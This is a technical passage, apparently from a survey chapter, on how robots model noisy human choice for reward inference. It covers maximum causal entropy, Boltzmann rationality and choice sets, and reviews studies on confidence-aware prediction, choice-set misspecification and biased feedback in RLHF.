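Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this. Someone choosing an action can't yet know how later chance events will turn out, so they maximised the entropy of each action given only what the person has seen so far. Leaving out discounting, the result is a softened version of ordinary planning:

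$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}(s'),\qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

The person then takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$. The model averages over chance events before it takes the exponential, so the lift and the stairs are equal again. Replacing $V^{\text{soft}}$ with the maximum over actions would restore full rationality.

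| Model | Path 3 out of three equal paths | Lift rather than stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over actions, with optimal Q-values | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise over whole paths (2008) | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Maximum causal entropy (2010) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When the surroundings are not random, the 2010 model is identical to the 2008 one, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. Otherwise, the older model counts the randomness of the surroundings as part of the entropy it maximises. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that a robot trained this way may head for the most unpredictable places. The causal version has remained in use, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to very large populations of interacting agents.

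Under maximum causal entropy, a fork with two equally good branches oddly has a soft value $\log 2/\beta$ higher than either branch, so at $\beta=1$ merely having the choice is worth 0.7 seconds in the model. This bonus lowers the probability of path 3 from 1/2 to 1/3. Ortega and Braun's formula with an even prior at each fork has no such bonus and gives 1/2. "Boltzmann-rational" is therefore an incomplete description of a model, because two designers can both use the term and predict different routes.

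The best test of these models on real behaviour is in Ziebart and colleagues' first paper. They collected 12 weeks of position data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments and no chance events, trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips, and tested it on the other 7,403.

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's real route | Trips where at least 90% of the distance matched |
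|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise over actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Noise over whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The whole-path model's improvements were statistically significant, but it was only slightly better than the other noisy model at guessing the route. The difference was larger in the probability each model gave to the routes drivers took, which was almost three times as high on average (a geometric mean) under the whole-path model. A robot that updates by Bayes' rule depends on those probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues also limited the drivers' options to a class of reasonably good routes, partly to speed up computation and partly to exclude loops.

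They tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter, adding noise to an optimal controller to produce five flawed attempts at hovering, and then learned a cost function from those attempts. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function makes such flights optimal. The maximum causal entropy model gave a controller that did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better. But the demonstrator was a program with random errors, which is close to what the model assumes, so the result is weak evidence about human pilots.

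### Corrections, commands and other choices

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula adds up every option the person could have taken. Roboticists call these options the choice set. When a robot shows someone two paths and asks which they prefer, the set contains exactly those two, and the formula becomes

$$P(\xi_1\text{ preferred})=\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}+e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}}$$

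This is the model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Systems that learn a reward function from pairwise preferences also use it. The calculation is the same as for the two routes in the tray example.

Most human behaviour doesn't come with a list of alternatives. Jeon and colleagues propose to treat it as a choice all the same. The designer has to specify a choice set $C$ and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into robot behaviour that the reward function can score. The probability that the person chooses option $c$ is then

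$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}$$

The expectation is there because one option may correspond to several possible paths.

| Behaviour | What the person could have chosen | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating a task | Any path | The path itself |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Any push | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
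| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Giving an instruction | Any instruction relevant to the task | A random path among those that fit the words |
| Praising or punishing | Praise or punishment | The robot's path, or the path the person expected |
| Leaving a room in some state | Any state the room could be in | A past course of action that leads to that state |

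Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do had a low reward, and avoid doing it next time. The same reasoning lets a robot learn from events it never saw. If the carpet beside a paved path is pristine, people have probably been avoiding stepping on it.

A robot can interpret an instruction better if it considers what else the person could have said. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still. By comparing the instruction with these alternatives, the robot can infer that the person probably wants something else. Alternatives also matter when the robot interprets punishment. Experiments have found that people reward and punish a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment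 as a preference for the path that the person expected.

Since every kind of feedback has a probability of the same form, a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the objective is fixed. The robot can also work out which kind to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated environments, demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. They add that a person's choice of feedback is also informative, since someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm reveals something by not nudging it.

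Designers can use the scheme to see what they need to specify, but not to decide which options belong in the choice set. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot doesn't observe an implicit choice set and may assume the wrong one, which can make its inferences worse.

### Near-copies of the same option

The Boltzmann model can make poor predictions even when the list of options is complete. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If we then add two equally good routes on the right that are almost the same as the first, each of the four gets 0.25. This halves the predicted chance that the person goes left, even though the left route is as good as before.

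The economist Gerard Debreu raised this duplicates problem against Luce's axiom in 1960. In the random-utility account, the problem arises because every route gets its own independent random term, so the right-hand side has three chances to look best and the left has one. In reality, a person in the mood to go right likes all three right-hand routes more, so the random terms for those routes are nearly the same.

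Bobu and colleagues argue that robots face this problem all the time. The paths of a robot arm form a continuous space, so nearly every path has countless near-copies. A path through open space has far more of them than one that squeezes between two obstacles.

Their alternative, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), adapts a rule by Gul and colleagues in which people choose an attribute first and then an option that has it. If a path's feature totals $f(\xi)$ serve as the attribute, the person picks a set of feature values by the Boltzmann formula and then picks evenly among the $n(\xi)$ paths that have exactly those values:

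$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\bar f}e^{\beta r(\bar f)}}\times\frac{1}{n(\xi)}$$

The sum counts each distinct set of feature values once, so exact copies share the probability of a single option. Two paths in a continuous space almost never match exactly, however. Bobu and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a sum of similarities:

$$P(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}k(\xi,\xi')},\qquad k(\xi,\xi')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(\xi)-f(\xi')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

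The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical features and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. If the three right-hand routes in the example are practically identical to one another and nothing like the left one, the denominator is 3 for each of them and 1 for the left route. The left route then has a weight of 1 against three weights of 1/3, so its probability returns to 0.5. If the right-hand routes had a similarity of only 0.5 to one another, their denominators would be 2 and the left route's probability would be 0.4.

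The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how close two paths have to be to count as similar. If it is tiny, no path counts as similar to any other, and if it is huge, all paths count as equally similar. In both cases the denominators are all the same and LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model, so its predictions differ from that model's only for bandwidths in between.

To compare the models, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Each person picked a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw the same routes plus two more on the right. The Boltzmann model predicts, from the first group's preference, that 23% of the second group will go left, while LESS predicts 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann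 prediction but not from the LESS one.

The second group had only 37 people, so the gap between 41% and 47.5% is two or three people. Both predictions also use the first group's 47.5% as if it were exact, although it comes from about 40 people and could easily be off by eight percentage points. The results are strong enough evidence against counting every copy as a separate option, but rather weak evidence for LESS in particular. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicts. They chose from a few lines drawn on a screen, whereas someone moving an arm isn't shown a list of options.

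The duplicates problem affects inference as well as prediction. The robot learns too little from a demonstration with many near-copies, because the Boltzmann denominator is large under every objective that makes the demonstration good, and too much from one with few. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations generated from each model, Bobu and colleagues found that LESS and the Boltzmann model each inferred the objective better than the other when the simulated people followed that model. The case for using LESS in inference therefore depends on whether real people behave as it predicts.

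They also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, with instructions to keep it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Such an arm has too many possible paths to list, so the robot compares each demonstration with a random sample of them. They tested how much the robot's conclusions depended on which sample it drew. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the other model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and the two were equally consistent with 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task, but in the task of avoiding the person's body, the models differed only with 1,000 paths.

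When the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations at once, the result reversed and the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues think that a few demonstrations with hardly any neighbours dominated the Boltzmann model's inference whichever sample it used. They had no record of what the participants really wanted, so they could not check whether the more consistent model was also more accurate. They leave open whether the Boltzmann model is preferable when demonstrations are plentiful and varied.

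### When the robot assumes the wrong options

LESS corrects how the robot counts the person's options but assumes that it has the right ones, and the robot may also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

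If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues studied cases in which the robot cannot detect the error this way. They simulated a person who demonstrates the best available route through a grid containing lava, and a robot that learns from the demonstration with either the right list of options or a wrong one. Regret, the reward lost by using the wrong list, can be negative because a wrong list sometimes happens to move the robot closer to the truth.

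| The robot's list | The best option | Mean regret | Usual effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Open to the person | 0.04 | Overconfident |
| Too long | Open to the person | −0.04 | Underconfident |
| Partly overlapping | Open to the person | −0.001 | Overconfident |
| Too long | Only on the robot's list | 0.228 | Underconfident |
| Partly overlapping | Only on the robot's list | 2.059 | No clear direction |

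The first two rows mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, swapping the person's set with the one the robot assumes reverses the sign of the regret. When both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is therefore zero. The error is harmless only on average, over an even mixture of assumed sets that are too large and too small, and a particular robot that assumes the wrong set can still do badly.

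Severe errors can arise when the person can't take the best option and the robot's list leaves out the bad options they turned down. The person's choice may then be the worst item on the robot's list. In one example, the simulated person has only two routes, both poor, and takes the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava, so the robot infers that the person likes long routes and lava, which is the opposite of the truth. Such errors are rare. The median regret was zero in every row, and one of the 24 cases in the last row accounts for about half of that row's total.

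Freedman and colleagues suggest making the robot's list of options too long, because a longer list is more likely to include the bad options the person turned down. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the reverse. Their user steers an assistive arm with a joystick and wants it to carry a cup of coffee upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of it. If the robot assumes that the user could have moved the arm in any way, the demonstration spills more than most of the alternatives, so the robot infers that the user wants the coffee spilled.

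Jonnavittula and Losey prove that in the worst case a robot becomes certain of the wrong objective if its list of movements the user could make is too long, and learns nothing if the list is too short. The robot can't just wait for the user to reveal their limits, because people try to show good movements. If a user can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and $\beta=5$, the chance that they ever flip it in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their robot therefore builds its own list from the user's demonstrations plus similar or simpler movements, such as the same movement with small random errors. Most of these added movements spill more than the user's did, so the robot can infer that the user was trying to keep the cup upright. Jonnavittula and Losey report that their method inferred people's objectives better than existing methods in simulation and in a user study.

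Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too long a list of options makes a robot overconfident if the person chooses perfectly, whereas Freedman and colleagues usually found underconfidence. When the person chooses noisily, either can happen, depending on whether the extra option resembles what the person did or what they passed up. In the tray example, one long trip gives $w=4$ a probability of 0.77. This falls to 0.69 if the robot wrongly believes that there is a second dry route just like the first, and rises to 0.84 if it wrongly believes that there is a second wet route.

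Neither piece of advice holds for every user. Freedman and colleagues drew their lists at random, which they concede is unrealistic, and their figures show worse results when the list is too long and the best option is out of the person's reach. People with limited movement who use a joystick are normally in this situation, so the short list suits assistive robots better. For a skilled demonstrator who could have done almost anything, a short list discards most of the information in the demonstration.

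People may also leave options out because they never think of them. Cundy and Filan point out that someone crossing a city chooses between walking, a taxi and public transport, rather than comparing every possible movement. Borrowing a friend's bicycle may not occur to them, even if it would be fastest. If they take a taxi, a robot that assumes they considered the bicycle may conclude that they enjoy taxi rides. Human observers seem to make some allowance for such oversights. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, had 47 people guess what an agent was building from the parts it had collected. A model that favoured easily predicted plans correlated with their guesses at 0.92, against 0.77 for one that weighed every plan, although the tasks were designed to make the two models disagree.

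Cundy and Filan add ready-made skills to the single actions a person can choose from, and keep the Boltzmann formula for the choice. They tested their method on players of Wikispeedia, a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. The method predicted the players' target articles considerably better than standard Bayesian IRL. In a separate test with a simulated taxi driver, it kept its advantage even when it knew only roughly which skills the driver had. Its drawback is the amount of computation it can need, because the robot sees individual actions and has to consider every combination of skills that could have produced them. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

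## How rational a person is taken to be, and what a robot does when no model fits

A designer who uses the Boltzmann model has to choose a value for $\beta$, which determines how much the robot learns from each action. In the tray example, suppose four robots each assume a different value of $\beta$ and all see the same long trip.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Probability that $w=4$ after one long trip |
|---|---|
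| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

If the person's real $\beta$ is 0.1, the last robot has no good reason to be almost certain, since such a person takes the long route on 48% of trips even if $w=1$. A robot that makes the opposite mistake and assumes $\beta=0.1$ wastes evidence, because it would have to see 35 long trips in a row to become as confident as the last robot is after one.

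### Why β and the scale of the reward are hard to separate

The Boltzmann formula contains $\beta$ only as a multiplier of the Q-value, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The tray example fixes the scale by setting the loss per second to 1. If the weight on time were unknown too, a person with $\beta=1$ who loses 1 per second and 4 for crossing the patch would behave just like a person with $\beta=\tfrac12$ who loses 2 per second and 8 for crossing.

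*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) fixes the scale of the reward by allowing only weight vectors of length 1. The choice of constraint affects $\beta$. Two people with $w=4$ and $w=1$ who both have $\beta=1$ when rewards are in seconds would have $\beta=4.1$ and $\beta=1.4$ under the unit-length rule. Comparing values of $\beta$ from studies that scale their rewards differently therefore makes little sense.

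Fixing the scale isn't always enough. If $w$ can take any value, someone with $w=4$ and $\beta=1$ takes the long route on 88% of trips, and so does someone with $w=3$ and $\beta=2$. The robot can tell them apart only if the choice changes. If the long route took 8 seconds instead, the first person would use it half the time and the second only 12% of the time.

### Inferring β and the objective together

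The robot can treat $\beta$ as another unknown instead of fixing it. It then applies Bayes' rule to a joint belief $b(\theta,\beta)$, in which each combination of an objective and a $\beta$ is a separate candidate. Dragan recommends this in her slides and calls the usual fixed $\beta$ a "hacky hyperparameter". Suppose the robot in the tray example considers only $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=5$, and starts with equal belief in all four combinations of $\beta$ and $w$.

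| Trips observed | Probability that $\beta=5$ | Probability that $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| One long | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Five long | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Three long, two short | 0.000005 | 0.53 |

One trip gives almost no information about $\beta$, because a single choice can't be inconsistent. Five identical trips suggest that the person chooses reliably, which also makes the evidence about $w$ stronger. The mixed trips move almost all the belief to $\beta=0.1$ and leave the belief about $w$ close to even.

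A robot with $\beta$ fixed at 5 would instead give $w=1$ a probability of 99% after the mixed trips, even though the person took the long route on most of them, because the person's mistakes add up to 3 seconds if $w=1$ and 4 seconds if $w=4$.

### Two readings of a low β

A low estimate of $\beta$ may mean that the person is erratic or, as in the random-utility account, that the robot's model leaves out one of their reasons. Suppose the person always takes the long route when a friend is sitting beside it and the short route otherwise. If the friend is there on three days out of five, the robot observes three long trips and two short ones and estimates $\beta=0.1$.

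The calculation is the same in both cases, but the robot should respond differently. If the person is erratic, more trips will eventually reveal $w$. If the robot's model has no term for friends, more trips of the same kind won't help, and the robot would do better to ask. In her slides, Dragan advises doubting the model when a person looks too suboptimal. This makes sense when the model is crude and the task is as easy as crossing a room. It is less convincing when the person steers a robot arm with a joystick, because people make many mistakes at that.

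### Confidence-aware prediction

A robot that only has to avoid a person can act on a low $\beta$ without knowing whether the person is acting irrationally or the model is wrong, since the person is hard to predict either way. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) therefore call $\beta$ "model confidence" in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their example is a quadcopter flying through a room where someone is walking.

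The robot assumes that the person is heading for a goal $g$ by a direct path. If $x$ is the person's position and $u$ is their next step, the Q-value is minus the length of the step and the distance then remaining:

$$Q(x,u;g)=-\lVert u\rVert-\lVert x+u-g\rVert$$

Suppose the goal is 3 metres straight ahead and the person takes a half-metre step sideways. This leaves them 0.54 metres farther from the goal than a step forwards would. At $\beta=10$, the sidestep is less than 1% as likely as the forward step, while at $\beta=0.05$ it is 97% as likely. A single sidestep therefore shifts much of the robot's belief towards low values of $\beta$.

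The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of $\beta$ and updates it after each measurement. Between measurements, it flattens the belief slightly so that older measurements count for less, because someone who was walking straight to the door may start looking for their keys. It predicts where the person will be by computing the probability of each position one step ahead, then two, and so on, averaging over its belief about $\beta$. The forecast is a narrow band leading to the goal when confidence is high, and spreads out in all directions when confidence falls. If there are several possible goals, the robot can infer the goal and $\beta$ together.

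The planner then rejects any point on a flight path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It also allows for wind or other disturbances pushing the quadcopter off its planned path, using a bound on the worst tracking error they could cause. Fisac and colleagues describe the resulting flights as collision-free with high probability, but that probability depends on the human model. They also approximate the risk of a whole flight by the risk at its most dangerous moment, which they acknowledge is optimistic. If ten moments each carry a 1% risk, the total could be between 1% and 10%. They rely on frequent replanning to correct any underestimate.

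Fisac and colleagues tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people and replaying them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive planner with planners that fixed $\beta$ at 0.05 or 10.

| Situation | Distance kept from the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows the goal and there are no obstacles | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
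| The person walks round a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about | Adaptive planner usually kept further away | Adaptive planner faster |
| The person walks to two known goals, then to an unknown one | Similar for all three | Adaptive planner several seconds faster |

The results support adapting $\beta$ over fixing it at an extreme value. Fisac and colleagues did not test a well-chosen value in between, so the results don't show that adapting $\beta$ would beat one. The tests also used recordings of people, who couldn't react to the quadcopter. Fisac and colleagues flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

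*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues) applies the argument to moving agents in general. Any of them may move in a way the predictor considered too unlikely, so a path can look safe when it isn't. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) follows it in letting both the goal and $\beta$ change over time.

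Lu and colleagues wanted to make the method faster. In earlier demonstrations, the robot moved slowly and avoided at most two people, because it had to calculate a probability for every position a person might reach. Their version instead draws 8,192 random samples. Each sample is a simulated path, with a goal and a $\beta$ drawn from the current belief and actions chosen using the Boltzmann formula. A graphics processor computes all the samples in parallel and can update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second.

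Lu and colleagues' robot moved among five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres at an average of 0.7 metres per second. At first it was too cautious around groups, because the forecasts of people's movements filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues then had the model treat fast movement as practically impossible for anyone the camera detected standing still. This freed up space, but people standing still do sometimes set off suddenly. They report near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed. They did not run a competing method in the same room, so the trial shows that the method can work at this speed but not that it is safer than others.

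### Objectives missing from the robot's list

When the robot is learning what to do from a person, a wider forecast isn't enough. It has to decide whether to change its own objective. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues use the joint belief over $\theta$ and $\beta$ to detect when the person wants something that isn't on the robot's list. If even the best objective explains the person's behaviour badly, the estimate of $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$. The robot raises a flag when the most probable $\beta$ is below some threshold $\epsilon$ under every objective:

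$$\arg\max_\beta\, b(\beta\mid\theta)<\epsilon\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

One example is a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. Its list of objectives includes moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Its choice set is a sample of 1,500 paths that are optimal for randomly chosen combinations of these objectives.

| Demonstration | Belief about the objective | Belief about $\beta$ |
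|---|---|---|
| Simulated, optimal for staying near the table | Concentrated on the right one | Highest value available |
| By a real person, staying near the table | Right one most probable, but less clearly | Moderately high |
| Simulated, optimal for staying away from the person's body | Spread almost evenly | Lowest values |

The last demonstration was perfect, but the robot's set of possible objectives didn't include the one the person was pursuing. A robot with a fixed, high $\beta$, which assumes that people act almost optimally, would have picked whichever of its own objectives fitted the demonstration least badly.

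Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses. A robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask what they meant. A robot doing a task on its own could ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on. It could also average over its belief about $\beta$ without any threshold, in which case such a correction hardly changes its belief about $\theta$. Ignoring the correction makes sense if somebody bumped into the arm, but it is a bad response if they were pushing a hot drink away from themselves, and the robot can't distinguish the two from $\beta$ alone.

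The test also misses some of the errors it is meant to catch. Bobu and colleagues note that a person may want something that isn't on the list of objectives while still behaving in a way that fits one of them quite well. In the tray example, suppose the person takes the long route every day to greet a friend. After five days, the robot assigns a probability of 93% to $\beta=5$ and 98% to the person minding the wet floor. A longer list of objectives makes this problem worse, because more kinds of behaviour will fit something on it. Bobu and colleagues expect that only a larger and more varied set of human input would expose the error.

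### Letting β vary within one person

The same person may be careful in one kind of task and clumsy in another. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that Ghosal and colleagues studied how the rationality parameter $\beta$ differs between demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, and fitted it to account for people's biases.

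Suppose someone in the tray example uses a joystick to steer a cart along the long route, and later says they prefer the short one. If the robot assumes $\beta=1$ for both the steering and the statement, it gives $w=4$ a probability of 0.35. If it instead uses $\beta=0.1$ for the steering, to account for the joystick being hard to control, the probability falls to 0.16, because the statement now affects the estimate much more than the steering does.

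Horter and colleagues go further and set $\beta$ separately for each answer. They work with language models rather than robots, but use the same Boltzmann model of pairwise comparisons. A second language model estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the formula

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(c-D)}}$$

turns this into a weight between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ is the level of $D$ at which the weight is one half, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls around that level. A suspect answer therefore has less influence on the reward model.

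They trained models on simulated preferences that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, the model trained with a varying $\beta$ gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed $\beta$. Unsurprisingly, no fixed value helped, because a single $\beta$ mostly rescales the learned reward and leaves the biased answers in the majority.

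How well the method works depends on the model that judges the answers. For types of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points, but where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, it barely rose. Lowering $\beta$ also only gives less weight to a biased answer. Someone who knew the direction of the bias could correct for it and still learn something from the answer.

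Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature of the task its own $\beta$. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may guide it carefully around a laptop but forget to keep it away from themselves. If $f_l(\xi)$ is the total of feature $l$ along path $\xi$, and $u_l$ is its reward weight, the model is

$$P(\xi)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_l\beta_l\,u_l\,f_l(\xi)\Big)$$

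Setting $\beta_l=0$ means that the person paid no attention to feature $l$. The difficulty with scale is worse here because the formula contains only the product $\beta_l u_l$, so a person who forgot about a feature behaves the same as one who doesn't care about it. To tell them apart, Merker and colleagues have a language model judge which features are irrelevant to the task, and they use statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find relevant features that the person neglected. The robot then discards what it had inferred about the neglected features and asks the person to compare paths that differ in them.

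In simulations, this approach recovered 13% more reward than standard questioning after five questions. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about also helped. However, Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in that study, so it tested the questions but not the robot's ability to identify those features. Some participants disliked having to concentrate on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

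### Worst-case models

A designer who doesn't trust any choice rule can ask only where the person could physically be. The set of all such positions is the reachable set. To compute it, the designer starts with the person's present state $x_0$ and repeatedly adds every state that some permitted action could produce:

$$\mathcal R_0=\{x_0\},\qquad \mathcal R_{k+1}=\{x+f(x,u)\,\Delta t\;:\;x\in\mathcal R_k,\ u\in\mathcal U\}$$

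Here $\mathcal U$ is the set of actions the person can take, $f(x,u)$ is how fast their state changes under action $u$, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. For a walker who can turn instantly, the reachable positions form a disc whose radius is their top speed multiplied by the time. A car needs a more complicated calculation because its position also depends on its speed and heading. If the state has four quantities, a grid with 1,000 values for each has a trillion cells.

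If the robot stays outside the reachable set at every moment, it can't collide with the person, whatever they want and however erratically they move. This guarantee requires accurate sensing and a correct limit on the person's speed, but not a list of goals or a value for $\beta$. If the designer assumes walking pace and the person runs, the guarantee no longer holds.

The drawback is that the set grows very quickly. The room in Fisac and colleagues' example is 3.66 metres square, and the person walks at about 1 metre per second. If they start in the middle, they could be anywhere in 88% of the room after two seconds and anywhere at all after 2.6 seconds. The quadcopter flies at no more than 0.25 metres per second, so it would have covered at most 65 centimetres by then. A planner that required complete safety would reject any flight longer than that. The person will take only one of the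 possible paths, so most of the space the robot avoids will almost certainly stay empty.

Setting $\beta=0$ models a person as moving at random, which is less cautious than assuming the worst case. A person who walks at 1 metre per second and picks a new random direction every half second will typically be about 1.6 metres from their starting point after five seconds, because many steps cancel out, whereas the reachable set extends to 5 metres. A robot with a very low $\beta$ can therefore underestimate how far a person with an unknown goal will walk. This may be why the planner with $\beta=0.05$ came closer than the adaptive planner to people who were avoiding the coffee spill, although Fisac and colleagues don't give a reason.

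The robot also can't infer what the person wants from a reachable set. In the tray example, both routes are physically possible whether $w$ is 1 or 4, so seeing the person take one of them doesn't rule out either value. The set assigns no probabilities to the routes, so the robot can't use Bayes' rule to update its belief about $w$.

Many planners are more cautious than those that trust a single forecast but less cautious than those that guard against the full reachable set. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) cites work on several kinds. Chance-constrained planners allow a small probability of collision, as Fisac and colleagues do with their 1% limit. Distributionally robust planners plan for the worst of the probability distributions close to the forecast. After their near misses, Lu and colleagues proposed combining confidence-aware forecasts with reachability methods.

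Conformal prediction, which the survey also covers, uses the forecaster's past errors. Suppose a designer has 99 recorded cases and measures how far each person ended up from the predicted position. The designer then draws a circle around the next forecast, using the 95th smallest error as the radius. If the new case is like the recorded ones, the circle will contain the person at least 95% of the time, even if the forecaster's assumptions about why people move are wrong. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so the misses could be concentrated among people who are dodging a spill. The guarantee may also stop holding when the robot changes its path, because people who react to the robot will no longer move as they did in the recordings.

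## People with systematic biases, false beliefs and limited foresight

Lowering $\beta$ lets a robot allow for mistakes, but only as noise. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the Boltzmann model never makes a worse option more likely than a better one. Someone with a systematic bias repeatedly departs from the best choice in the same direction, so they may usually choose a worse option.

Suppose the person in the tray example has not seen the wet patch. To them, the choice is between 4 seconds and 6 seconds, so with $\beta=1$ they take the short route on 88% of trips, whatever $w$ is. After one short trip, a robot that assumes they know about the patch raises its probability that $w=1$ from 0.5 to 0.86, when it should stay at 0.5, as it does for a robot whose model includes the fact that they haven't seen the patch.

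More trips make the first robot's error worse. If the person takes nine short trips and one long one, roughly their average mix, the robot's odds on $w=1$ rise to almost four million to one, even if $w$ is really 4. Random mistakes at the rate the robot expects don't build up like this, because the person's better choices outweigh them. Inferring $\beta$ along with $w$ doesn't help, because someone who repeats the same mistake every day looks very reliable to the robot, like the person who always took the long route to greet a friend.

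Cundy and Filan found the same effect with their simulated taxi driver, who sometimes drove to a familiar place first, even when this was not the best route. As the number of observed trips grew, standard Bayesian IRL assigned less and less probability to the driver's true objective. The version that was given the driver's habitual routes continued to assign that objective a high probability.

A robot often can't tell whether the person has seen the patch, but it can treat this as another unknown. In the following figures, the initial probability that the person has seen it is 50%, and a person who hasn't seen it doesn't discover it along the way.

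| Trips observed | Probability that they haven't seen the patch | Probability that $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One short | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Five short | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Someone who knew about the patch and had $w=1$ would still take the long route about once in four trips. An unbroken run of trips by the short route therefore suggests that the person doesn't know about the patch, and the estimate of $w$ moves back towards even.

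A model can also predict behaviour well but be wrong about what the person wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A robot that assumed this person wanted to smoke would correctly predict that they will smoke tomorrow, but it might also buy them more cigarettes.

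### False beliefs about what actions do

People can also be wrong about the effects of their own actions. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a classic study in which people's judgements about thrown objects were closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's, because people tend to underestimate inertia. Reddy and colleagues model such a person with the maximum causal entropy formula from earlier, but replace the true transition probabilities $T$ with the ones the person believes in, $\hat T$:

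$$Q^{\text{soft}}_\theta(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big(r_\theta(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\text{soft}}(s')\big)$$

The reward here may also depend on the state the person reaches. The person's choices are nearly optimal in the world they imagine, but perhaps not in the real one.

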